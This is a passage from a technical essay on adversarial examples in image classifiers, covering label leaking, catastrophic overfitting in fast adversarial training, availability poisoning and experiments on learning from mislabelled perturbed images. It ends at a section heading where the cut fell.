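An attack that uses the true label has access to something that the network does not. Let $X$ be a held-out image, $Y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the perturbation. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it obeys the rule

$$I(Y; X, \delta) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; \delta \mid X)$$

The last term measures how much information the perturbation adds about the label once the image is known. If the attack uses the model's own prediction, the image and the fixed weights determine $\delta$, so this term is zero. It is also zero if the attack targets the least likely class or a class drawn at random without regard to the true label. If the attack uses the true label, the term can be positive, and can be as large as the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the image.

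Suppose a dataset contains many blurred photographs of dogs, 70% labeled "wolf" and 30% labeled "husky", and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two groups. The best possible classifier always predicts "wolf" and is right 70% of the time. True-label FGSM adds one pattern to the wolves and another to the huskies, so a classifier that has learned the patterns can label every photograph correctly. An attack that uses the predicted label adds the "wolf" pattern to every photograph, so the best possible accuracy stays at 70%.

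The network receives only the sum $X + \delta$, which cannot contain more information than $X$ and $\delta$ do as separate inputs. The images also have to be held out, because a network may have memorised the labels of its training images. Its predictions, and any perturbations based on them, can then contain information about those labels that the images do not.

This argument fits the ImageNet results, since accuracy rose when the attack used the true label and fell when it didn't. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) seemed to find an exception. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class attack, which never uses the true label. The network classified 92.3% of clean test images correctly, but 95.2% of FGSM examples at an $\epsilon$ of 16. Na and colleagues concluded that label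 leaking is a natural result of adversarial training, whether or not the attack is given true labels.

However, their FGSM test did use the true label. When they tested the same network with the least-likely-class attack, accuracy was 90.7%, below the clean score. Their result shows that a network can learn to benefit from true-label perturbations without seeing any in training, but not that a test attack without the true label can raise accuracy. The ImageNet experiments provide weaker evidence of this kind of learning. In a network trained on the least-likely-class attack, accuracy under true-label FGSM rose from 72.9% to 76.2% as $\epsilon$ went from 2 to 8.

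### Gradients at the clean and the perturbed image

Na and colleagues explained their result by comparing the gradient at a clean image with the gradient at its own adversarial version. Let $s$ be the sign of the loss gradient at the clean image $x$, so that FGSM produces $x + \epsilon s$. If $\epsilon$ grows slightly, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = s \cdot \nabla_x L(x + \epsilon s)$$

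At $\epsilon = 0$ this rate is positive, because every entry of the gradient is multiplied by its own sign. As $\epsilon$ grows, the gradient may change direction. Once its dot product with $s$ is negative, increasing $\epsilon$ further lowers the loss.

They measured the correlation between the two gradients on 128 test images. In a 20-layer network trained on one-step attacks, the correlation dropped quickly as $\epsilon$ grew, and was slightly negative for $\epsilon$ between about 1 and 3. They also found that an image's gradient after an FGSM step closely resembled its gradient after a least-likely-class step. This similarity would explain why training on one attack affects the response to the other.

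This correlation is between the gradients at the clean and perturbed versions of one image, while the gradient-correlation explanation of class information is about the gradients of different images. The two correlations can vary independently. For example, in a linear two-class model, the gradient has the same direction at the clean and the perturbed image, so the loss never turns back down, but the perturbation reveals the label perfectly.

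Na and colleagues offer the negative correlation only as a possible cause. The correlation was small, and a loss that falls from its peak may still stay above its value on the clean image. The loss curve in the blog post falls below that value, so the mechanism can be strong enough to cause this in at least one network.

An account based on the shape of the loss is compatible with the information argument, because the argument limits only the best possible classifier. Real classifiers leave much of the information in an image unused. A careful person could probably have labeled many of the 23.4% of clean images that the ImageNet network misclassified. A perturbation computed from the image alone adds no information about the label, but it could make the existing information easier for the network to use, much as sharpening a blurred photograph can make a street sign legible. The attack and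 the network together form a second classifier of the original image, which could be more accurate than the network alone.

The blog post speculates that least-likely-class attacks might leak labels too. Images of one class may share a least likely class, so the perturbation would correlate with the true label. That correlation adds no information beyond what is in the image, though a real network might still benefit from it. Neither Kurakin and colleagues nor Na and colleagues observed a net benefit in their main tests.

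The same reasoning applies to the 12-point gain on ImageNet. Part of the gain may come from new information about ambiguous images, and part may come from the network more easily using what was already visible. Accuracy alone cannot separate the two, because the image and the perturbation both indicate the true class.

### When the network follows the perturbation instead of the image

Giving the attack a label unrelated to the image can separate them. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, an extreme phenomenon related to label leaking.

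Training on FGSM examples takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, and at first it gives some protection against both attacks. Then, often within a few passes through the data, accuracy against FGSM rises sharply and accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as this sudden divergence between accuracy against the attack used in training and accuracy against a stronger one. Accuracy against FGSM also rises on test images, so this is not ordinary overfitting to the training images.

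He et al. trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. They gave each image a random label, perturbed the image with an FGSM step that raises the loss on that label, and checked whether the network then predicted the label. With ten classes, a random label would match the prediction 10% of the time, and a normal network should match it even less often because the attack pushes the image away from the label. After catastrophic overfitting, the network predicted the random label more than 90% of the time when $\epsilon$ was 16/255 and about 40% when it was 8/255.

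This is strong evidence for the label claim. The images had no connection with the labels, so the network could only have gotten the labels from the perturbations. Each perturbation had also become evidence *for* its attack label, although it was computed to be evidence against that label. When He and colleagues gradually enlarged the step for one image, the probability of the attack label first fell, as intended, and rose again only as the step approached its full size.

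With the smaller $\epsilon$, the network still used the image. It classified 99.3% of ordinary FGSM examples correctly, where the perturbation and the image indicate the same label. When the perturbation was made with a random label, the network predicted that label only about 40% of the time.

He and colleagues call the label signal "self-information", because the network itself produces it through its gradients. To locate it, they examined the first layer's channels, each of which is the output of one filter applied across the whole image. When they removed the channel whose output varied most, accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on clean images, about 76%, changed by only 0.4 percentage points. In a network without catastrophic overfitting, removing the corresponding channel lowered FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. Removing the channel affected clean images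 more in a wider network, where clean accuracy fell by 10.4 points and FGSM accuracy by 92.4.

More attack iterations do not always prevent the collapse. He and colleagues also trained networks on multi-step attacks with an $\epsilon$ of 16/255, and adding iterations did not help when the step size was 12/255 or more.

### Rival accounts of the collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the collapse geometrically. After it, a new decision boundary lies along the direction of the FGSM perturbation, so a small step in that direction fools the network more often than a full step. This agrees with the loss curve in the blog post, but it doesn't specify which class the network should assign beyond the boundary. In the random-label test, the network assigns the attack label after a full step, whatever the picture shows.

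They also found a collapse that looks different when they used a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. No new boundary appeared, and the perturbations became too short to work. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not always involve a network that reads labels from perturbations.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They added a simple striped or blocky pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with one pattern for each class. FGSM training with an $\epsilon$ of 4/255 or 6/255 was stable on the original images but collapsed when the added patterns were about as strong as $\epsilon$. When the patterns were much weaker, the network ignored them and training did not collapse. It also did not collapse when the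 patterns were much stronger and were enough on their own for robust classification.

The network used both the pictures and the patterns before the collapse, but only the patterns afterwards. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut that lets the network rely on easy, non-robust features instead of learning harder, robust ones. Their experiment identifies one condition that triggers the collapse, while the random-label test shows how a collapsed network treats FGSM perturbations, so both accounts can be correct.

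If the collapse occurs because the network reads a class pattern in the perturbations, preventing the pattern should prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and added a penalty to the training loss when a perturbation came close to its class average. With an $\epsilon$ of 16/255, ordinary training ended with 76.6% accuracy against FGSM and 0% against ten-step PGD. The penalty prevented the collapse, with accuracies of 44.2% and 34.0%. The method also worked for other networks and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These results support the class-pattern explanation, although an added penalty can also stabilise training in other ways.

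The pattern must be small compared with the rest of the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the perturbations of different classes and found that the classes were clearly separated before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. So the network began to use the label signal just when the perturbations as a whole had become harder to tell apart. A pattern can have little effect on such summary measures and still determine the network's predictions.

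In a 2025 follow-up, *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, Pan and colleagues found that, after the collapse, the label information from certain samples transfers to others. Adding it to a different image makes the network much more likely to assign the intended label. The source can be a plain grey image. Since that image contains no animal or vehicle, the class pattern in its perturbation must come from the label and the weights. Their defence generates such patterns during training and uses them to remove label information from the perturbations.

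### What a linear model can recover

In all these experiments, the network that reads the perturbation also helped create it, so during training it may have learned a code that other networks can't read. A stronger test of whether perturbations carry label information would use a new network to read perturbations from an ordinary classifier.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, a study of a form of data poisoning. An availability attack adds small perturbations to training images, without changing their correct labels, so that models trained on them perform badly on clean images. It can be used to protect personal photographs that others might collect without permission. Adversarial perturbations from an already trained classifier work well in these attacks.

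Yu and colleagues fitted a linear model to the perturbations alone, labelling each one with the class of its image. For comparison, they fitted another to clean CIFAR-10 images, and they repeated both tests with a small two-layer network.

| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Targeted adversarial perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |

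These perturbations are much closer to being linearly separable by class than the images are, since a linear model can classify all or nearly all of the perturbations correctly. For untargeted perturbations, the class of the image is also the attack label, so the result is directly relevant to the label claim. A targeted perturbation can reveal the original class in other ways, because the target may depend on that class and a step towards the target also tends to remove features of the original class.

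The figures are training accuracies, so Yu and colleagues scored the models on perturbations they had already seen. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the high scores, because a linear rule with 3,072 inputs can typically fit arbitrary two-class labels for only about 6,000 images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The same kind of model also reached only 49.9% on the clean images. The high scores therefore reflect a real regularity in the perturbations, but they do not measure how accurately the fitted rule would classify perturbations of new images or natural photographs.

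These results also count against the idea that iterative attacks hide the label. The perturbations came from an attack with 250 PGD steps per image, and a linear model could still recover the class of nearly all of them. Label leaking may disappear with iterative attacks because the attack keeps adapting to the network, even though another model can still classify the perturbations easily.

The regularity does not depend on ReLU units either. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with the smooth tanh function in the network that produced the perturbations, the linear model reached 92.7% accuracy on untargeted perturbations and 100% on targeted ones.

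### Why readable perturbations spoil training data

A network trained on the perturbed images can lower its loss by learning what birds and lorries look like, or by learning the much simpler patterns that the attack has added. Yu and colleagues argue that it does the second, which they call a shortcut. Once the network can predict the training labels from the patterns, further training does little to make it learn what the pictures show. Clean test images lack the patterns, so the network fails on them.

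A ResNet18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 94.69% of clean test images correctly. After training on adversarial examples with their original labels, it classified only 6.25% correctly. Zhao and colleagues see catastrophic overfitting as a weaker version of the same process, in which the network still learns enough from the images to classify clean ones with moderate accuracy.

To test the shortcut explanation, Yu and colleagues made patterns without using images or a network. For each class, they chose one corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it. They enlarged each coordinate of a point into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, arranged the patches as an image, and reduced the pattern's intensity until it was hard to see. A ResNet18 trained on photographs with these patterns added reached 13.5% accuracy on clean test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

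Linear separability alone was not enough. Patterns with independent pixel values instead of patches lost most of their effect under ordinary training, which crops and flips the images at random. A useful shortcut evidently has to survive such changes.

Later work also disputes that perturbations must be linearly separable to spoil training data. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) found that "autoregressive" perturbations do so effectively, although logistic regression fits only 39.58% of them. The other kinds it tested were almost perfectly separable, and it suggests that separable patterns are an easy solution for attacks to find. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) uses this common separability to detect poisoned data. A linear network fits only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so a much better fit suggests poisoning. The autoregressive counterexample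 shows that a network can learn a shortcut that a linear model cannot, but it does not affect the finding that linear models can read adversarial perturbations.

### A readable label need not be a natural feature

For the random patches, the label claim clearly holds but the feature claim fails. The patches identify the class of every training image, and networks learn them readily, but a photograph of a bird would contain the "bird" patch pattern only by chance. Similarly, the channel that He and colleagues removed from a trained network was essential for reading labels from FGSM perturbations but almost irrelevant to classifying clean photographs.

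An experiment in the blog post goes further by using a three-layer network with random initial weights. The network was apparently untrained, since the post doesn't mention training. The author took the signs of its input gradients on handwritten digits and fitted a linear model to predict the digit from them. The post reports a "96% validation error", which must mean accuracy, since guessing among ten digits would give a 90% error. Because the loss gradient depends on the attack label, even random weights turn each label into a different pattern. A linear model can learn these patterns even though they reflect nothing about how people write digits.

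Adversarial perturbations from trained classifiers, unlike the random patches, may contain real features of other classes. Yu and colleagues' network had 6.25% accuracy on clean images, below the 10% expected from guessing, whereas the random patches left accuracy slightly above 10%. Learning only meaningless patterns would not push accuracy below chance. Learning real features of other classes would, because training would have taught the network to associate those features with the wrong labels.

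## Do networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples learn the real classes?

Accuracy below chance is only an indirect sign that perturbations contain real class features. If they do, a network that learns to pair each perturbation with its target class should classify natural images better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with perturbation learning, which is still the main evidence that perturbations contain these features.

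### The procedure

They started with a 50-layer residual network, ResNet-50, trained in the ordinary way. They did this once for CIFAR-10 and once for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. The rest of the experiment has four steps:

1. Take a training image with true label $y$ and choose a target class $t$.
2. Run a PGD attack towards $t$ for 100 steps, keeping the Euclidean length of the perturbation within $\epsilon$.
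3. Discard $y$ and store the perturbed image with the label $t$.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone, and test it on ordinary test images with their true labels.

For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ was 0.5 with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, would change each value by about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the new training set looks like the original photographs with the wrong labels.

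If the attack exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should do no better than guess, as Engstrom and colleagues argued.

### Random targets and a fixed shift

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, they drew $t$ from all the classes with equal probability. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images therefore kept their true label, but a picture of a frog was equally likely to get any of the ten labels, so the visible content of an image did not help predict its label.

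With a fixed shift, every image got the label of the next class in the list, and the last class got the label of the first. In CIFAR-10, every dog is labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". A network can fit these training labels perfectly from the objects pictured, without using the perturbations, but it will then label a clean picture of a frog "horse". A network has a reason to label that picture "frog" only if it has learned frog features from the perturbations on the dogs.

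Engstrom and colleagues use a simple feature to show why the fixed shift is the stricter design. The feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by only 0.1, so it is robust. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack. The attack raises the average to 0.1, which gives the new network a weak but real cue. With two classes, the fixed shift swaps the labels, so every image labelled "cat" is a dog. The attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, so it still points to the wrong class. If the attack could move a feature by 1.5, the value would rise to 0.5, and the feature would point to the right class even with swapped labels.

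Random targets therefore allow robust feature leakage. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this leakage accounts for part of the accuracy in that design. Engstrom and colleagues say this concern was one of the main reasons for the fixed shift.

### The results

The new networks scored well above chance on clean test images in both designs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
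|---|---|---|
| Original images with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial examples, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial examples, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the restricted ImageNet set, 118 of the 203 original classes are kinds of dog, so unless the test set was balanced, a network that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. However, neither design would teach a network to do that, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and the fixed shift gives the dog pictures some other label.

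Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images in the same classes. The network trained with random targets scored 55% and the one trained with the fixed shift scored 44%. Both scores were higher than expected from the usual relationship between scores on the two test sets, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of the original test images.

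The random-target result is more informative about the gradient-correlation explanation than the fixed-shift result. In the random-target experiment, the images labelled "frog" show all ten classes, so what they have in common must come mainly from the perturbations, and it must also occur in clean pictures of frogs. With the fixed shift, all the images labelled "frog" show dogs, so the perturbations might share something that appears only when the attack starts from a dog. A convolutional network can recognise the same texture in different parts of an image, so perturbations could share class features without matching pixel by pixel, even if their average is close to zero.

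### Perturbations from a robust model

If the new network simply learned whatever an attack adds, the choice of model used to compute the attack should not matter much. In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They scored the fixed-shift networks on the test set twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels shifted as in training. A high score on the shifted labels means the network learned from the visible content.

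| Source of the perturbations | True test labels | Shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust model | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With perturbations from the standard model, the new network relied mostly on the perturbations, even though the visible content also predicted its training labels. With perturbations from the robust model, it relied mostly on the visible content and labelled frogs as horses. So training on mislabelled, perturbed images produces good accuracy on the true labels only if the perturbations come from a model that relies on non-robust features. The contrast also makes it hard to attribute the 43.7% to leaked robust features, since a robust model should supply those at least as well as a standard one.

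The visible content still had some influence in the standard case. The network gave 16.2% of the test images the shifted label. Another 40.1% got a label that was neither the true nor the shifted one, an average of about 5% for each of the eight remaining classes, or about a third of the shifted label's share.

The two sources also differ in how strongly their perturbations affect the model. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a small perturbation usually does not change a robust model's prediction. The robust model therefore probably did not classify many of the "adversarial" examples in the second row as their target class. This means the comparison cannot separate the kind of feature in a perturbation from the strength of its effect, although the definition of a non-robust feature closely links the two.

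With random targets, perturbations from the robust model gave 25.2% accuracy on the true labels. This is above chance, as expected if the perturbations contain faint robust cues and nothing opposes them. All of these scores come from the end of training. Accuracy was higher earlier in the runs with the robust model, but Ilyas and colleagues had no fair way to choose a stopping point because their validation images had the same artificial labels as the training images.

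The fixed shift also addresses the case of a useful robust feature mixed with a brittle, useless one. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would stay tied to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on clean images. The networks in the experiment did not fail, so the perturbations must contain brittle features that are useful in themselves.

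### Replications on other datasets

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* extends the experiment to other datasets and other limits on the perturbation. Kumano and colleagues used a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. Their random targets always differed from the true class, so no picture of a frog was ever labelled "frog". This made the visible content slightly misleading even when the targets were random.

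| Limit on the perturbation | Targets | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| Euclidean length | Fixed shift | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| Change to each value | Random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| Change to each value | Fixed shift | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Number of pixels changed | Random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Number of pixels changed | Fixed shift | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |

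Kumano and colleagues cite the first row's figures, rounded to 92%, 54% and 77%, in their later paper on wide networks as evidence that perturbations contain class features. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-shift result of 42.8% is very close to the original 43.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports another CIFAR-10 replication with a ResNet-50, which gave 62.0% with random targets, close to the original 63.3%. With the fixed shift it gave 33.4%, ten points below the original but still far above chance.

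The effect is weaker in the lower rows of the table. When the attack could change only a few pixels, the fixed-shift networks classified about 1% of the digits and clothes correctly. This is far below the 10% expected by chance, which means the networks had learned the visible shapes and applied the shifted labels to them. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels may not be enough to override an object that covers much of the picture. Even so, networks trained on few-pixel perturbations with random targets reached 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

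Kumano and colleagues also put the perturbations on images of random noise. This removes any help from the original photographs, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture labelled "horse". Networks trained on the perturbed noise scored between 26.2% and 33.2% on clean digits and clothes, depending on the limit, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10. The researchers think noise may be too unlike natural photographs for a network trained on it to learn features that work on photographs. So the CIFAR-10 result, unlike the others, has so far depended on real photographs under the perturbations.

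### Biomedical images

In April 2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended the test to five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). The researchers trained a 16-layer wide residual network on each dataset and kept the training images it classified correctly. They perturbed these towards random targets with 100 steps of PGD, changing each value by at most 4/255, and trained a new network of the same type on the perturbed images.

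They did not start any network from weights trained on other images, because those weights would have carried over features learned from those images. They compared 32 training configurations for each dataset, so that a poor choice of settings would not distort the comparison. Some medical conditions are much rarer than others, so they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of each class's accuracy.

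The new networks scored well above chance on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, balanced accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on the original images. On PneumoniaMNIST, it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Doubling the perturbation limit to 8/255 raised some scores slightly and lowered others by more, but all stayed well above chance.

The study did not include a fixed shift or perturbations from a robust model, so leaked robust features could explain part of the accuracy on the datasets with many classes. PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes. If the target was always the wrong class, as the researchers' description of the training set as mislabelled implies, then choosing random targets there swapped the labels. The visible signs of pneumonia would have been associated with the wrong label, which makes the 81.62% accuracy stronger evidence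 than the PathMNIST result.

The researchers also used adversarial training to discourage networks from using non-robust features. This lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. They conclude that non-robust features contribute to ordinary performance, although adversarial training may also lower accuracy in other ways.

On images altered by blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained networks instead outperformed the ordinary ones, scoring 45.78% against 24.89% on PathMNIST and 60.90% against 27.72% on OctMNIST. Networks trained only on the perturbations lost accuracy much as ordinary ones did, and scored only slightly above chance on most of the datasets. The features in the perturbations thus predict disease in images like those in the original dataset, but are often unreliable when image quality changes.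 All the networks were convolutional and worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so it is unknown whether the same holds for vision transformers or for scans at clinical resolution.

### Training sets with and without non-robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10 instead of isolating them. They took an adversarially trained network and looked at its penultimate layer, whose values the final layer combines into logits. If $g(x)$ stands for these values, they built a replacement $x_r$ for each training image $x$ by solving

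$$\min_{x_r} \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2$$

The search started from another randomly chosen training image and ran for 1,000 gradient steps. The result kept the label of $x$. It should then match $x$ in the features that the robust network used, while any other features should come from the starting image and be unrelated to the label. The same procedure with a standard network produced a "non-robust" training set, whose images tended to look like their starting images and therefore seemed mislabelled.

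Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way, without any adversarial training, and tested them on the original test images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Under attack, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, "robust" set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
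| Standard, "non-robust" set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust. This counts against the view that the usual training method makes networks vulnerable whatever the data. The "non-robust" set also supports the feature claim, because a network trained on its pictures, which looked mislabelled, classified clean images with 87.68% accuracy. Both results held for networks whose architecture differed from the one used to build the set.

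The "robust" set did not transfer all of the robustness, however, and the gap grows under stronger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the experiment with a limit, $\epsilon$, on the change to each pixel value. At an $\epsilon$ of 3/255, a network trained on the "robust" set kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255, it kept 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

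The replication attributes the gap to non-robust features that reappear when a new network learns from the "robust" images. When the researchers used this network to build another training set, the images looked more like the "non-robust" set than the "robust" one. They argue that features depend on how a network processes an image as well as on the data. If so, the original experiment made non-robust features less useful to the new network but did not remove them from the data.

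### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example computed for one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training images. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to features the networks share. If a brittle pattern predicts "frog" in natural images, separately trained networks are likely to learn it, and a perturbation that contains it will affect them all.

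If this explanation is right, architectures that learn the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50 should learn more from its perturbations and be fooled more often by its adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-shift examples from the ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on clean images. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures with higher clean accuracy were also fooled more often.

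The pattern was the same when they counted an attack as successful only if the other network gave the chosen target class. This test is more convincing because general fragility could explain why a damaged image causes some mistake, but not why two networks make the same one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that do not transfer, and new networks could not learn the classes from them. Engstrom and colleagues found that this case falls on the same trend line as the five architectures.

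Five architectures are a small sample, and networks with similar designs may respond alike for reasons that have little to do with the data. But a shared design quirk would not by itself help networks classify clean images, so it cannot explain their accuracy on those images.

### What Ilyas and colleagues claimed

Ilyas and colleagues make a broad central claim in their 2019 paper: "Adversarial vulnerability is a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". They narrow it in a footnote, writing that non-robust features do cause adversarial vulnerability but that their findings do not exclude other causes, and citing Nakkiran's perturbations as an example. They argue that the existence of useful non-robust features is enough to show that the vulnerability will persist unless training discourages networks from using them.

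The experiments support well the narrower claim that standard attacks produce perturbations from which a new network can learn to classify natural images, even when the visible content of its training images doesn't match their labels. Whether the new network discovers the features in these perturbations or copies them from the first network is a separate dispute. One network reached 63.3% accuracy using mostly non-robust features, but this doesn't show what share of an ordinary network's 95.3% depends on them.

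Engstrom and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples do not come purely from the dataset. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that a given network never learns, and they suggest that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features behind adversarial examples.

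## What has been proved about learning from perturbations?

Experiments show that perturbation learning works, but not how a faint pattern can outweigh a clearly visible object that contradicts the label. Kumano and colleagues explain this for two-layer networks in two papers from 2024. Both papers deal with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the sign of the network's single output gives its prediction. In both, the perturbation is roughly a weighted sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* assumes that the training images are nearly orthogonal. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* allows any training images but requires a very wide network.

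### A linear boundary from orthogonal images

The orthogonal-data proof uses a network with one hidden layer of $m$ leaky ReLU units. Each unit leaves a positive input unchanged and multiplies a negative input by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Half of the output weights are fixed at $1/\sqrt{m}$ and half at $-1/\sqrt{m}$. Training adjusts only the hidden layer and runs for unlimited time with infinitely small steps.

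In 2023, Frei and colleagues proved that such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary if its training images are nearly orthogonal. For $N$ training images $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, the prediction for an input $z$ is the sign of

$$f_{bdy}(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n \, y_n \, (x_n \cdot z)$$

where training determines the positive weights $\lambda_n$. In effect, each training image votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more if it resembles $z$.

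The orthogonality condition is very strict. If all the image vectors have the same length, no two may have an absolute cosine similarity above $\gamma^3/(3N)$. With 1,000 images, the limit is at most 0.00033. Two random vectors with 3,072 entries, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, typically have a similarity of about 0.018. In their later paper, Kumano and colleagues describe the condition as hard to meet with real data.

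### The perturbation as a weighted sum

The proof considers an attack on $f_{bdy}$ instead of on the network's own output. The gradient of $f_{bdy}$ is the same for every input:

$$q = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k \, y_k \, x_k$$

A perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ towards the target label $t_n$ (+1 or −1) is therefore

$$\eta_n = \epsilon \, t_n \, \frac{q}{\|q\|}$$

All the perturbations lie along one line, and their direction along it depends only on the target. The training images are nearly orthogonal, so they cannot cancel each other in the sum. The product $q \cdot x_n$ has the same sign as $y_n$, so anyone with $q$ and the training images could recover every training label.

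Other attacks produce variations of the same sum. An attack that limits the change to each pixel uses the sign of each entry of $q$, and one limited to a few pixels keeps only the largest entries. An attack on the network's own output weights the two classes unequally. At a training image of class +1, for example, it gives the other images of that class more weight than those of class −1.

### Mislabelled images against perturbations

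A new network now trains on the perturbed images $x_n + \eta_n$ with the labels $t_n$. If these images are also nearly orthogonal, the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies again, with new weights $\lambda'_n$:

$$\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n (x_n + \eta_n) \cdot z = \sum_n \lambda'_n t_n (x_n \cdot z) + \epsilon \sum_n \lambda'_n t_n^2 \, \frac{q \cdot z}{\|q\|}$$

Since $t_n^2 = 1$, the target labels drop out of the last sum. Dividing by $\sum_n \lambda'_n$, which is positive, leaves

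$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n (x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \epsilon \, \frac{f_{bdy}(z)}{\|q\|}$$

The first term comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second is the original boundary function multiplied by a positive number, so it always pushes toward the first network's prediction. The perturbations reinforce each other because each one points toward its own label, whatever that label is.

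A small example shows how the two terms compete. Take three training images with three pixels each: $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$ in class +1, and $(0, 0, 2)$ in class −1. They are orthogonal and equally long, so they get equal weights, and $q$ points along $(1, 1, -1)$. A perturbation of length 0.5 towards +1 is then $(0.29, 0.29, -0.29)$, and one towards −1 is its negative. Suppose that the random targets are −1, +1 and +1:

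| Original image | True label | Target | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | +1 | −1 | (1.71, −0.29, 0.29) |
| (0, 2, 0) | +1 | +1 | (0.29, 2.29, −0.29) |
| (0, 0, 2) | −1 | +1 | (0.29, 0.29, 1.71) |

If the new weights are equal too, the new network's boundary function is $z$ times the average of the perturbed images after each is multiplied by its target. This average is $(-0.38, 0.96, 0.38)$. The original images contribute $(-0.67, 0.67, 0.67)$ to it, and the perturbations contribute $(0.29, 0.29, -0.29)$.

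The first network assigns the test input $(1, 1, -1)$ to class +1. In the new network, the mislabelled images contribute −0.67 to its score and the perturbations +0.87, so the answer is again +1. For the training image $(2, 0, 0)$, the contributions are −1.33 and +0.58, and the new network gives it the wrong label −1. (A perturbation of this size breaks the orthogonality condition, so the example illustrates the formula but not the theorem.)

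### When the perturbations win

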